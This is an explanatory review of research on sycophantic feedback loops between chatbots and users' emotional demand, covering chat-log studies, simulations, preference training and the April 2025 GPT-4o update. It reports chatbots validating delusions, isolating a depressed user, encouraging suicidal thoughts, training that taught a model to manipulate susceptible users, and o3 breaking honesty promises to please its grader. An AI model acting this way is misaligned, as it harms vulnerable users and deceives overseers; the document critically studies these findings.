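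*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) comes closest to the formula for loop gain. It multiplies an "echo gain", the strength with which the chatbot reflects the user's belief, by a "flattery gain", the user's susceptibility to it. In the simplest case, beliefs lock in once this product exceeds the rate at which the user would drift back to a neutral view. Similarly, demand in the two-equation model grows without limit once km exceeds 1 − r, the share of demand that fades each week. Beliefs in the paper's model instead settle at one of two extremes. A slight initial leaning can decide which, and only strong outside evidence gets the user out. Ghosh and colleagues chose the gain values for illustration, so the model shows that a threshold can exist but doesn't show that any real user has crossed it.

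### From beliefs to emotional demand

The part of these models that describes the chatbot also applies well to emotions. The chatbot is responding to what the user has just expressed, whether it picks the fact that best supports an opinion or the words that best fit a mood.

The user's half of the Bayesian model fits comfort-seeking poorly. An ideal reasoner never forgets evidence, so the effects of even weak flattery can accumulate over a hundred rounds, but the effects of comfort wear off. If most of Ines's extra demand fades between visits, replies that would eventually convince a Bayesian may have no lasting effect on her. People can also get enough comfort for one day, while users in the Bayesian model never tire of agreement.

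A more basic gap is that these models leave out user demand. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the simulated user talks for 100 rounds whatever happens and never decides whether to come back. They acknowledge that they studied only beliefs, and that people in delusional spirals often also spend excessive time with the chatbot and withdraw from others.

An emotional loop might be harder to break in one respect, because kind words may comfort a user even when she knows why the chatbot produces them. Evidence stops being convincing once she knows the chatbot selected it to please her. Chandra and colleagues quote a participant in earlier research who described a sycophantic chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

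Beliefs about the chatbot could connect the two kinds of loop. If Ines becomes convinced that the chatbot understands her better than her sister does, she has a reason to talk to it more often, and a sycophantic chatbot will tend to support that belief as it does her others. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that feedback can strengthen such beliefs, as well as paranoid ones, and so deepen a user's attachment.

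### Conversations with simulated users

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. To test whether this could happen between a user and a chatbot, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play the user and another play the chatbot. In every conversation, the user first said that coworkers had not invited them to lunch and asked whether the exclusion was deliberate. The researchers varied the user's initial level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran ten conversations of ten turns for each combination of paranoia level and persona, 300 in all, and a third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

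They measured amplification as the last rating minus the first. Because both speakers' ratings might rise for separate reasons, they also tested whether the paranoia in one speaker's message predicted the other's next rating, controlling for the pairing, the point in the conversation and each speaker's own earlier paranoia. It did in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

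The first number is more trustworthy than the second. It measures how an actual chatbot model responds to a suspicious message, at least under the instructions it had. The second measures how the same model responds when told to act as a person, so the 0.37 may just be a second measurement of the model's mirroring. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking.

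In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated something closer to emotional demand. Twenty simulated students chatted, quarrelled and, when stressed, confided in a friend or a chatbot. A language model used each exchange with the chatbot to adjust the student's scores, including one for dependence on AI. In all ten simulated classrooms, an affirming chatbot led to more dependence than having no chatbot.

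Much of this loop was built into the simulation's rules. A student's dependence score was also the probability that the student would choose the chatbot over a friend. Once the score reached 0.40, the student sent the chatbot a prewritten message about dependence, with a label that influenced the scoring model. In the classrooms without a chatbot, no rule could raise the score. Tamai and Dan describe these mechanisms themselves and state that their variables "do not measure effects on human users".

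Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares the two in customer-service-style exchanges. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and expressed uncertainty twice as often. A simulation whose users are too polite to snap at a flattering chatbot, or to leave, would overstate the strength of the feedback loop.

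The larger problem is that the demand response takes place mostly outside the conversation. A simulated user will lie awake afterwards, get bored, make a friend or reach for the phone the next morning only if a programmer has written a rule for it. Researchers can use simulated users to measure the supply response across thousands of personalities without putting anyone at risk, but they need human participants to measure k. In their essay on socioaffective alignment, Kirk and colleagues accordingly call for research on real interactions instead of simulated ones.

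*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) takes a first step in that direction by fitting a model of two-way influence to the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. This model fitted the logs better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The users' influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, while the chatbot's influence on them lasted longer. The model tracks delusional statements, not requests for affection, and its better fit does not prove that the chatbot caused what the users went on to write.

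## What logs of real conversations show

Chat logs record what both sides wrote and in what order, so researchers don't have to rely on a user's memory or on a programmer's rules for how users behave. Researchers can tell from a single conversation whether the replies change with the user's messages. They need months of one person's logs to tell whether that person comes back sooner or asks for more, and few have had access to those, so logs have provided more evidence about the supply response than about the demand response.

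### Whether replies follow the user's emotions

People who use companion apps often post screenshots of their chats. For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues collected screenshots posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. They used an image-reading model to extract more than 30,000 short dialogues, and it was about 90% accurate in a check of 200 screenshots. Another model, trained on Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion, scored each message from 0 to 1 for each of eight emotions.

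Chu and colleagues paired each user message with its reply and estimated how much the reply's score rose with the message's. The slope for joy was 0.33, so if one message scored 0.3 higher for joy than another, its reply tended to score about 0.1 higher. They also compared the average scores of chatbots and users.

| Emotion | Slope from user's message to reply | Chatbots' average compared with users' |
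|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.33 | Higher |
| Love | 0.31 | No clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.19 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.17 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.12 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.11 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.09 | No clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.07 | No clear difference |

Every slope is positive, as expected if chatbots supply the emotion users seek, and the slopes are steepest for joy and love. The chatbots also followed users' emotions over the course of a dialogue. The team measured how closely a chatbot's emotional ups and downs matched the user's, allowing for a lag, then repeated the measurement with randomly paired users and chatbots. The match was closer for real pairs, so the chatbots were not just sending everyone the same cheerful replies.

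Chu and colleagues conclude that chatbots amplify emotions as well as mirroring them, because after a user's message first scored above 0.5 on an emotion, the reply scored higher on that emotion than the average chatbot message. This shows that chatbots react to a burst of emotion, but not that they return more than they receive. The slopes are well below one, so a much more joyful message gets a slightly more joyful reply. Errors in the emotion scores would flatten the slopes, so the true slopes may be steeper. A strong loop is also possible with a slope below one, because the gain depends on how users react to the replies as well.

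The screenshots have other weaknesses as evidence. Users tend to share exchanges that are funny, shocking or touching, and half of the dialogues had five turns or fewer. For seven of the eight emotions, the user's score usually passed 0.5 before the chatbot's did. This suggests that users set the tone, but the chatbot may have set it before the screenshot began. Both may also be following the same script, as in a roleplayed wedding, where the user and the character will both write joyfully regardless of who influenced whom.

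### Matching fades in longer conversations

If users and models kept matching each other's emotions, their messages should stay similar or become more similar. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) tested for this kind of adaptation, which linguists call accommodation, in 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between pairs of people. It scored how closely each message resembled the previous one in vocabulary, use of small words such as "the" and "of", markers of rapport such as thanks and apologies, and how positive or negative it was, then averaged the four scores to get an accommodation score.

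In both sets of conversations, accommodation fell during roughly the first tenth to fifth of the exchange. It then levelled off between people but kept falling with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's matching of the user's sentiment fell fastest, but it declined in only 57% of conversations and rose in the other 43%.

This is evidence against the simplest loop, in which user and chatbot converge on ever stronger feelings. It is weaker evidence against a loop in which the chatbot supplies more and more affection, because the score measures similarity, not warmth. If Ines replies "ok, thanks" to a message full of delight, the two messages are dissimilar, however much affection she received. ChatGPT's messages contained more emotional language than users' messages, so a drop in similarity could mean that users became less warm while ChatGPT stayed warm.

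Mitiaeva and Xiao also found that emotional language in a ChatGPT message did not clearly predict whether the user's next message would resemble it more closely. If such language made users want much more of it during the conversation, their messages might have become more like ChatGPT's. But this test is indirect, since a user can want more comfort without imitating ChatGPT's style.

The conversations also differ from those in companion apps. The ChatGPT conversations came from a public collection of general use. The human pairs weren't having intimate conversations either, but discussing topics on which the organisers had given them reading material. ChatGPT may well match users less as a long essay-editing session goes on, even if a companion character keeps matching them through a long flirtation.

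### Who leads in conversations that end in harm

The most detailed logs come from people whose conversations went badly wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 users, many of them reached through a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Where the model is known, most of the chats were with GPT-4o. Mehta and colleagues fitted their model of two-way influence to essentially the same logs.

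The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for the content of messages, such as a claim that the chatbot is sentient or an expression of romantic interest. A language model then applied the codes to every message, using the three previous messages as context. To check the model's coding, team members coded 560 messages themselves. The model's codes matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.566, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the human coders was only slightly higher, at 0.613. Reliability varied widely by code, and for claims by the chatbot to abilities it lacks, the kappa between the model and people was just 0.08.

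The paper reports markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in its introduction, but more than 70% in a chart caption. Both figures include messages that may not be flattery, because one of the six markers is summarising what the user said to signal understanding, which a good listener also does. That marker occurred in 36.3% of chatbot messages. Telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance, which occurred in 37.5%, is closer to flattery in the ordinary sense.

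The chatbot's flattery is already so constant that it can hardly become more frequent in response to users, though it could become more extravagant. Romantic messages are more informative because they are less common. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

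Both figures are consistent with users' messages strongly prompting intense replies, but they probably overstate the effect. "As usual" means the average across all the logs, which include long discussions of physics and mathematics. A chatbot's romantic messages will mostly appear in conversations that are already romantic, even if no single message from the user prompts them. Comparing these moments with calmer ones in the same conversation would better isolate the effect of the user's messages.

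Mehta and colleagues came closer to doing this, for delusions. Their model predicts each message from both speakers' earlier messages, so it can separate the chatbot's reaction to the user from its tendency to continue as before. On average, a chatbot's own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion, while the user's earlier messages raised those odds by about a quarter. The chatbot's messages also raised by nearly half the odds that the user's next message would endorse a delusion.

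A user's delusional message had a large immediate effect on the chatbot, but more than half of that effect was gone by the chatbot's next turn. The effect of the chatbot's own messages on its later ones took about two and a half turns to halve, and new messages kept renewing it. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push.

If affection works in the same way, a chatbot could stay intensely affectionate after the user has calmed down. The user would receive more affection than from a chatbot that simply mirrored them, but the chatbot would adjust less when the user sought less affection. Mitiaeva and Xiao found a related kind of inertia in ordinary ChatGPT use. How closely one message matched the last predicted how closely the next would match, about nine times as strongly as in conversations between people. Neither result establishes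 whether affection persists in this way. A topic that lasts for many messages, such as a supposed discovery in physics, would also make a chatbot appear to be influenced by its own earlier messages.

### Romantic messages and longer conversations

Conversation length is one of the few measures of demand that researchers can take from a single log. Moore and colleagues counted the messages remaining after each one and tested whether the count was higher after messages with a particular code. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Chatbot claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations.

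The calculation mostly shows that long conversations contain more romance. It cannot show that romance keeps people talking, because it adjusts for a message's relative position in the conversation. A message halfway through a conversation of 40 messages has 20 still to come, while one halfway through a conversation of 400 has 200. Among messages at the same relative position, those with more messages after them therefore come from longer conversations. People may write more because the chatbot has declared its love, or a long conversation may give romance more time to develop.

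Moore and colleagues allow for causation in either direction, writing that such topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement". To distinguish the two, researchers could compare conversations that had reached the same number of messages, say 30, and see whether those that turned romantic at that point lasted longer. Even then, the difference might arise because the users who turned to romance had more free time.

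### Validation that escalates and validation that repeats

The 19 users had all suffered harm, so their logs cannot show what usually happens when someone seeks validation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched a much broader sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger version rated the disempowerment potential of the rest from none to severe.

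Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind of severe potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. More than 95% of the ratings were within one step of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale, since "mild" is within one step of everything except "severe".

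The team also rated each conversation for the user's vulnerability, attachment to the model, reliance on it and tendency to treat it as an authority. Disempowerment potential generally rose with each of these. Some of the most strongly attached users had named the model as their husband or girlfriend, recorded anniversaries, and kept files to restore its personality in each new conversation. These signs of emotional fusion might come from a strong loop, but they are equally what one would expect if people brought an intense need for a partner to Claude. A single model also made all of a conversation's ratings from the same transcript, so a line such as "you're the only one who understands me" could have raised several of them at once.

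In conversations where users' beliefs were at risk of distortion, users most often sought validation, received it, built on it and sought more. The distortion escalated in most of these conversations. One group of users began with suspicions and ended with elaborate stories of organised surveillance, while Claude confirmed each step with phrases such as "SMOKING GUN".

Users also asked for moral verdicts, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude often answered confidently. They asked repeatedly, but the conversations mostly did not escalate. Requests for scripts, such as what to text a boyfriend, tended to follow the same pattern, although a substantial number did escalate.

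Ines's complaint about her sister is much closer to the requests for a verdict than to the stories of surveillance. If her conversations followed the usual pattern, she might ask three times in an evening whether she was right to be angry and get the same answer each time, without either her or Claude escalating. This fits the doubts about applying models of belief to emotions, because a conspiracy theory can always absorb another event, but there may be only so many ways to tell someone that her anger makes sense.

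Even the finding about escalation has a selection problem. Sharma and colleagues described the course of only those conversations they had already rated moderate or severe. A conversation that began with a mild suspicion would reach that level if it escalated but not if it faded, so escalation would be more common in the selected conversations than among all users who sought validation for a suspicion. The descriptions were also several steps removed from the conversations, because Claude summarised each one, software grouped similar summaries, and Claude then judged the course of each group. Because the team could not link a user's conversations, someone who asked for one verdict per conversation, first every day and then every hour, would have appeared stable.

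### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average, and this was true for all three kinds of disempowerment.

Users' approval ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. These users often expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had drafted and then deciding that "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. Developers can therefore use low ratings to detect harm that users notice, but may find high ratings in conversations where users were harmed without noticing.

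These ratings matter mainly for the loop between model generations. To test whether training would push a model towards disempowering replies, the team wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model, of the kind used to train Claude, to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model did not favour these answers the way users appeared to, but it did not select against them either.

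The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A loop across model generations could cause this rise, but so could a change in who rates conversations. If newer models make fewer technical mistakes, for example, fewer people will complain about code, and personal conversations will make up more of the ratings. The rise was also spread over several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it.

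The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that disagreed with them. People in troubled marriages may be grateful for any patient answer, including one that takes their spouse's side seriously.

### Heavy users over several months

OpenAI has the best view of demand because it can follow the same account from day to day. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for up to three months, starting in late 2024. Automatic classifiers checked each conversation for cues from the user, such as affection or a request for support, and from ChatGPT, such as pet names. For users who were active on at least 14 days, the team fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations containing each cue.

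Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, though for each cue a small group of users showed a clear increase. If a strong loop were common among heavy users, many more of them should have shown an increase, so this is some of the better evidence that runaway growth is unusual. It doesn't rule out a weak loop that had already levelled off, which would also produce a flat line.

Two features of the method could hide some growth. The team measured the share of conversations with a cue, not their number, so a user whose conversations were all affectionate would show no increase after going from two a day to ten. Users also entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode. For some, that day will have been exceptional, perhaps the worst day of a crisis, and their later conversations would be calmer even if ChatGPT was slowly making them more dependent.

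The users whose emotional cues increased over time might be in a strong loop. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in the users' lives had caused the increase, and the accompanying trial studied a different group of people. In a further result relevant to Ines, users who had given ChatGPT standing instructions had about the same rates of emotional cues as those who had not. But people use such instructions for many purposes, such as getting shorter answers, so this is weak evidence about users who ask for a close friend.

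Character.AI users might be more likely to form a feedback loop, since many of them come for a relationship. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users in the United States, 237 of whom also donated their chats, totaling 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% of those surveyed called companionship their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9% of the donors had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. People evidently receive a good deal of affection from chatbots they say they use for something else, although some of it is part of a story they are acting out.

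People who had used Character.AI for longer also reported using it more intensively. The researchers describe this as consistent with a "potential reinforcement cycle", in which use deepens engagement and engagement encourages use. However, they compared different people at a single point in time, and they measured intensity from the survey, not the chats. If casual users get bored and leave, those who remain after two years will be keener on average even if nobody's interest has grown. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of filtering, with more intensive users more likely to be using chatbots a year later.

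### Why the order of messages is not enough

Complete logs let researchers establish whether a chatbot became warmer before a user began visiting more often. Researchers can also test whether the chatbot's past messages help predict what the user will write next, beyond what the user's own past messages predict. Economists call this Granger causality, and Mehta and colleagues rely on the same idea. Despite the name, a positive result does not establish that the chatbot's messages caused the user's.

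Something outside the chat, like the illness of Ines's father, can affect the emotional intensity of both the user's and the model's messages, and it may not appear in the log. For example, a user entering a manic episode may never mention that he has stopped sleeping.

Imperfect coding makes the mistake more likely. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues used, about a third of the user messages that the classifier marked as delusional were not delusional according to most human coders, and it missed about a fifth of those that were. When the classifier misses early signs of delusion in a user's messages, the chatbot may still respond to them. Its reply then contains information about the user's state that the coding of the user's messages lacks, so the reply will help predict the user's next message even if it has no influence on the user.

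Comparing each user only with themselves at other times removes the effect of stable traits, such as long-standing loneliness or a taste for warmth. An episode of illness that develops over the same days as the conversations can still distort the comparison. More data would not solve this, because if illness drives both sides of the loop, more logs would only show the same misleading sequence with greater precision.

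## How models come to give users the intensity they ask for

An illness or a lonely week can change both sides of a logged conversation at once, which makes it hard to tell how one side affects the other. Researchers can avoid this problem when they study the model's side by running experiments on the model. They can also examine how users' approval shapes the model's manner during training.

### How ratings become behaviour

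A language model begins by learning to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant, usually in three stages:

1. They show the model good replies, written by people or by other models, and train it to imitate them.
2. People compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices, a second model, called a reward model, learns to score any reply.
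3. The first model writes replies to a large number of messages. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose Ines complains about her sister, and the model could give either of two equally useful replies, one warmer than the other. If people choose the warmer one 55% of the time, the formula gives it a score 0.2 higher. The third stage magnifies this advantage. Developers normally add a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the warmer reply by e^(0.2/β). A model that used to give the warmer reply half the time will then give it 88%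 of the time at β = 0.1, and 98% of the time at β = 0.05.

This calculation excludes everything that happens after the choice. If the warmer reply leads Ines to open the app more often over the next three months and call her sister less, its score stays the same. A single rating can mislead even as a measure of what people like. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found warm models more engaging than cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points to 4 over twenty conversations.

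Preference training can also teach a model to supply more warmth when a user seems to want it, because the score depends on the user's message as well as the reply. For example, people may like sympathy in response to news of a bereavement but find it odd in response to a question about sales tax. Considerate listeners adjust their warmth in the same way, but the ratings don't distinguish a need for comfort that comes from a bereavement from one that earlier replies helped to create.

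### Training on users' own approval

Paid raters usually reveal little about themselves, so a model can learn only what pleases them on average. But a thumbs-up in a chat app comes from the user whose messages the model has just answered, so training can tailor replies to particular kinds of user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

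In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged them. The background notes for this group hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when something other than hints of gullibility distinguished the groups.

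With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy. Such tests could therefore miss a loop in which a model responds strongly to a few users while its average behaviour looks normal. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to prevent the targeting, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

Williams and colleagues decided in advance which simulated users would reward encouragement, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, and the simulated users never returned, so their demand had no chance to grow over later visits. The result does show that training a model on user approval can teach it to single out susceptible users and give them the encouragement they reward.

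### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, a related problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies.

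OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's checks before release had not caught the problem. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released the update. In such trials, the company looks at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a more affirming model brings people back more often, the extra visits could count in its favour and help determine which model is released next.

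OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement on the same episode, attributes the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help when users come to regret the flattery, but a user who depends on a chatbot may stay satisfied with it for years.

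In its longer account, OpenAI also said it was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not yet added either to its pre-release checks. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a release even when user trials looked good.

The episode is strong evidence that a company's use of user approval can increase the emotional intensity its model supplies. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up data in particular, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also made ChatGPT more affirming for everyone, including people who had never asked for affirmation. The closest it came to responding to individual users was through memory, which OpenAI said made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

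### Models that aim to please the grader

Training can also lead a model to act on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

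In an early version of o3, the copy trained to believe that the grader valued finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. In a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. More training had made the model's behaviour depend far more on what it believed the grader valued.

None of these tasks involved emotional conversation, and Højmark and colleagues stress that the tendency can vary with context. If the tendency did carry over, a model might supply affection because it expected graders to like it, whatever the user had asked for. A rule against encouraging dependence might then work only where the model expected enforcement, so the model could pass a test for emotional reliance and still tell Ines that it had missed her.

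### A rising baseline

A gradual change is easier to miss than the sudden one OpenAI caught within days. Kirk and colleagues measured the trend in relationship-seeking by giving 100 models the same 100 prompts, taking one reply to each, and having GPT-4.1 score it from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year between 2023 and 2025 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

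Every model answered the same prompts, so needier users cannot explain the rise either. But the trend does not show whether models have become more responsive to demand. In the two-equation model, the average would rise with either a higher s0 (the warmth a chatbot shows a user who asks for none) or a higher m (the extra warmth it adds for each unit of demand). Comparing the trend for neutral prompts with the trend for emotional ones would help to distinguish a rise in s0 from a rise in m.

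The cause is also uncertain. Preference training or developers' deliberate choices about personality could have produced the rise. GPT-4.1 may also score newer models higher partly because they write more naturally.

### When the user asks for more

The clearest evidence that models supply what users ask for comes from a check Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial to see whether participants could change the warmth of their assigned model. Midway through test conversations, simulated users asked the model to talk like a close friend, for example, or to act more like a tool. Models given their style through written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. The trial instead set each model's style by directly changing its internal activity, which kept the shift below a quarter of a point even at extreme settings.

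An ordinary request can therefore change a model's warmth about as much as the trend across models does in four years. Something similar happened when Ines asked her chatbot to talk to her like a close friend. Users can also make a model cooler by asking. The effect is weaker evidence about demand that builds slowly, because developers train models to follow plain instructions.

Users often show a need without making a request. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports a test in which models judged who was in the wrong in online posts. The posts stayed the same, but in some conversations the user first mentioned their recent emotional state. When the user mentioned distress, Claude's rate of switching from blaming the writer to excusing them rose by 16 percentage points, even though the user had not asked for a kinder verdict.

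### When the user opens up and steps back

The loop also depends on what happens when users seek less intensity. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) created simulated users who varied how much they disclosed about themselves during a conversation, from everyday facts to painful fears. They compared the replies of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, with those of human supporters in an existing collection of emotional support chats. To make the comparison fair, they selected human conversations in which disclosure rose and fell in a similar way.

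All eight models showed more empathy, validation and agreement than the human supporters, both when users opened up and when they stepped back. Kwok and colleagues also tested whether each behaviour rose and fell over the conversation as it did among people. The table shows how many models followed a detectably different pattern. Validation appears twice because two benchmarks, AnthroBench and ELEPHANT, measure it differently.

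| Behaviour | User opens up | User steps back | User opens up, then steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Validation (ELEPHANT) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Validation (AnthroBench) | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Empathy | 5 | 4 | 8 |

For agreement and framing, most models were hard to tell apart from people while users were opening up, but nearly all differed from people once users stepped back. This pattern is not general, because empathy does not fit it and the two measures of validation gave opposite results.

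One conversation with GPT-4.1 is an example of such a divergence. When the user talked about keeping to a tight budget for building a loft, the model briskly praised the plan. When the user returned to the budget after disclosing something painful, the model sympathised about how tough sticking to it was and told the user not to lose heart.

A separate experiment on four of the models confirmed that earlier disclosures have a lasting effect. A stretch of deeper disclosure produced 38 detectable differences from conversations that had stayed light throughout, counting each behaviour separately for each model. After four more turns of light conversation, 30 of these differences were still detectable, at a median of 58% of their original size. In a feedback loop, this lag would keep a model supplying more intensity for a while after the user had begun to seek less. Responding to earlier disclosures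 can also be good care, as when GPT-5.6 Sol remembered a student's panic attacks while helping with a school project. Kwok and colleagues did not test whether users would find such replies attentive or unnecessary.

### Apps that are warm from the start

Companion apps may respond in a narrower range of ways. For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine characters, including people with depression, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress. They set Replika to act as each character's boyfriend or girlfriend and collected 1,674 exchanges. Replika supported or mirrored the user in 90.9% of its replies and refused or set a boundary in 1.4%.

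That 1.4% amounts to 23 replies, and 18 of them went to one hostile character, an "incel" who resented women. Replika never set a boundary with the two characters who had depression, and 355 of its 372 replies to them were supportive or mirroring. When one of them was withdrawing from other people, Replika replied, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

Supply was again high throughout. But the categories would have hidden most increases, because a mild "that sounds hard" and a declaration of devotion would both count as supportive. The scenarios were also meant to be risky, so there were few calm conversations for comparison.

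If companion apps do start near their limit of emotional intensity, a general-purpose chatbot that starts out polite and becomes affectionate on request may be more prone to a feedback loop, because its intensity can increase further.

Models sometimes don't reply more warmly as users become more emotional. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose emotions built up in five stages, from tentative remarks about an awkward moral situation, through blame and frustration, to open challenge and weary defiance. GPT-4o and four smaller models mostly remained polite, but their replies often stayed flat as the user grew more heated. Some repeated the same refusal word for word, and others offered a stock phrase of sympathy and then moralised.

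This is evidence against a general tendency to match the user's intensity. But many of these users were defending conduct such as theft and wanted an argument more than affection, and a warm reply might have looked like approval. The models, which included versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, are also several generations old.

### Drifting out of character

A model's character can shift during an emotional conversation even when nobody asks it to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models while they played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The recordings differed mainly by how close the role was to the usual helpful assistant, with theatrical or fantastical roles at the far end. They used this scale to track how far each model moved from its normal character.

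In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to their normal behavior when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Emotionally vulnerable messages were among the triggers. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Drift away from a model's normal character makes harm more likely. When Lu and colleagues caused this drift before making a harmful request, the model complied more often. Drift does not necessarily make a model warmer, since the characters at the far end of the scale include hermits as well as romantics.

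The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. This suggests that models respond quickly to the intensity users ask for, with little carryover from earlier turns, which seems to conflict with the lasting effects that Kwok and colleagues found. But users write each message in reaction to earlier replies, so the latest message can reflect much of the earlier conversation.

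Drift in simulated conversations is harder to interpret because the simulated users are language models too. *The Assistant Axis* used three different models to play the user, and the drift appeared with all of them. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model settles into the character its training reinforced most. Some of the drift in simulations might therefore happen without any demand from a user.

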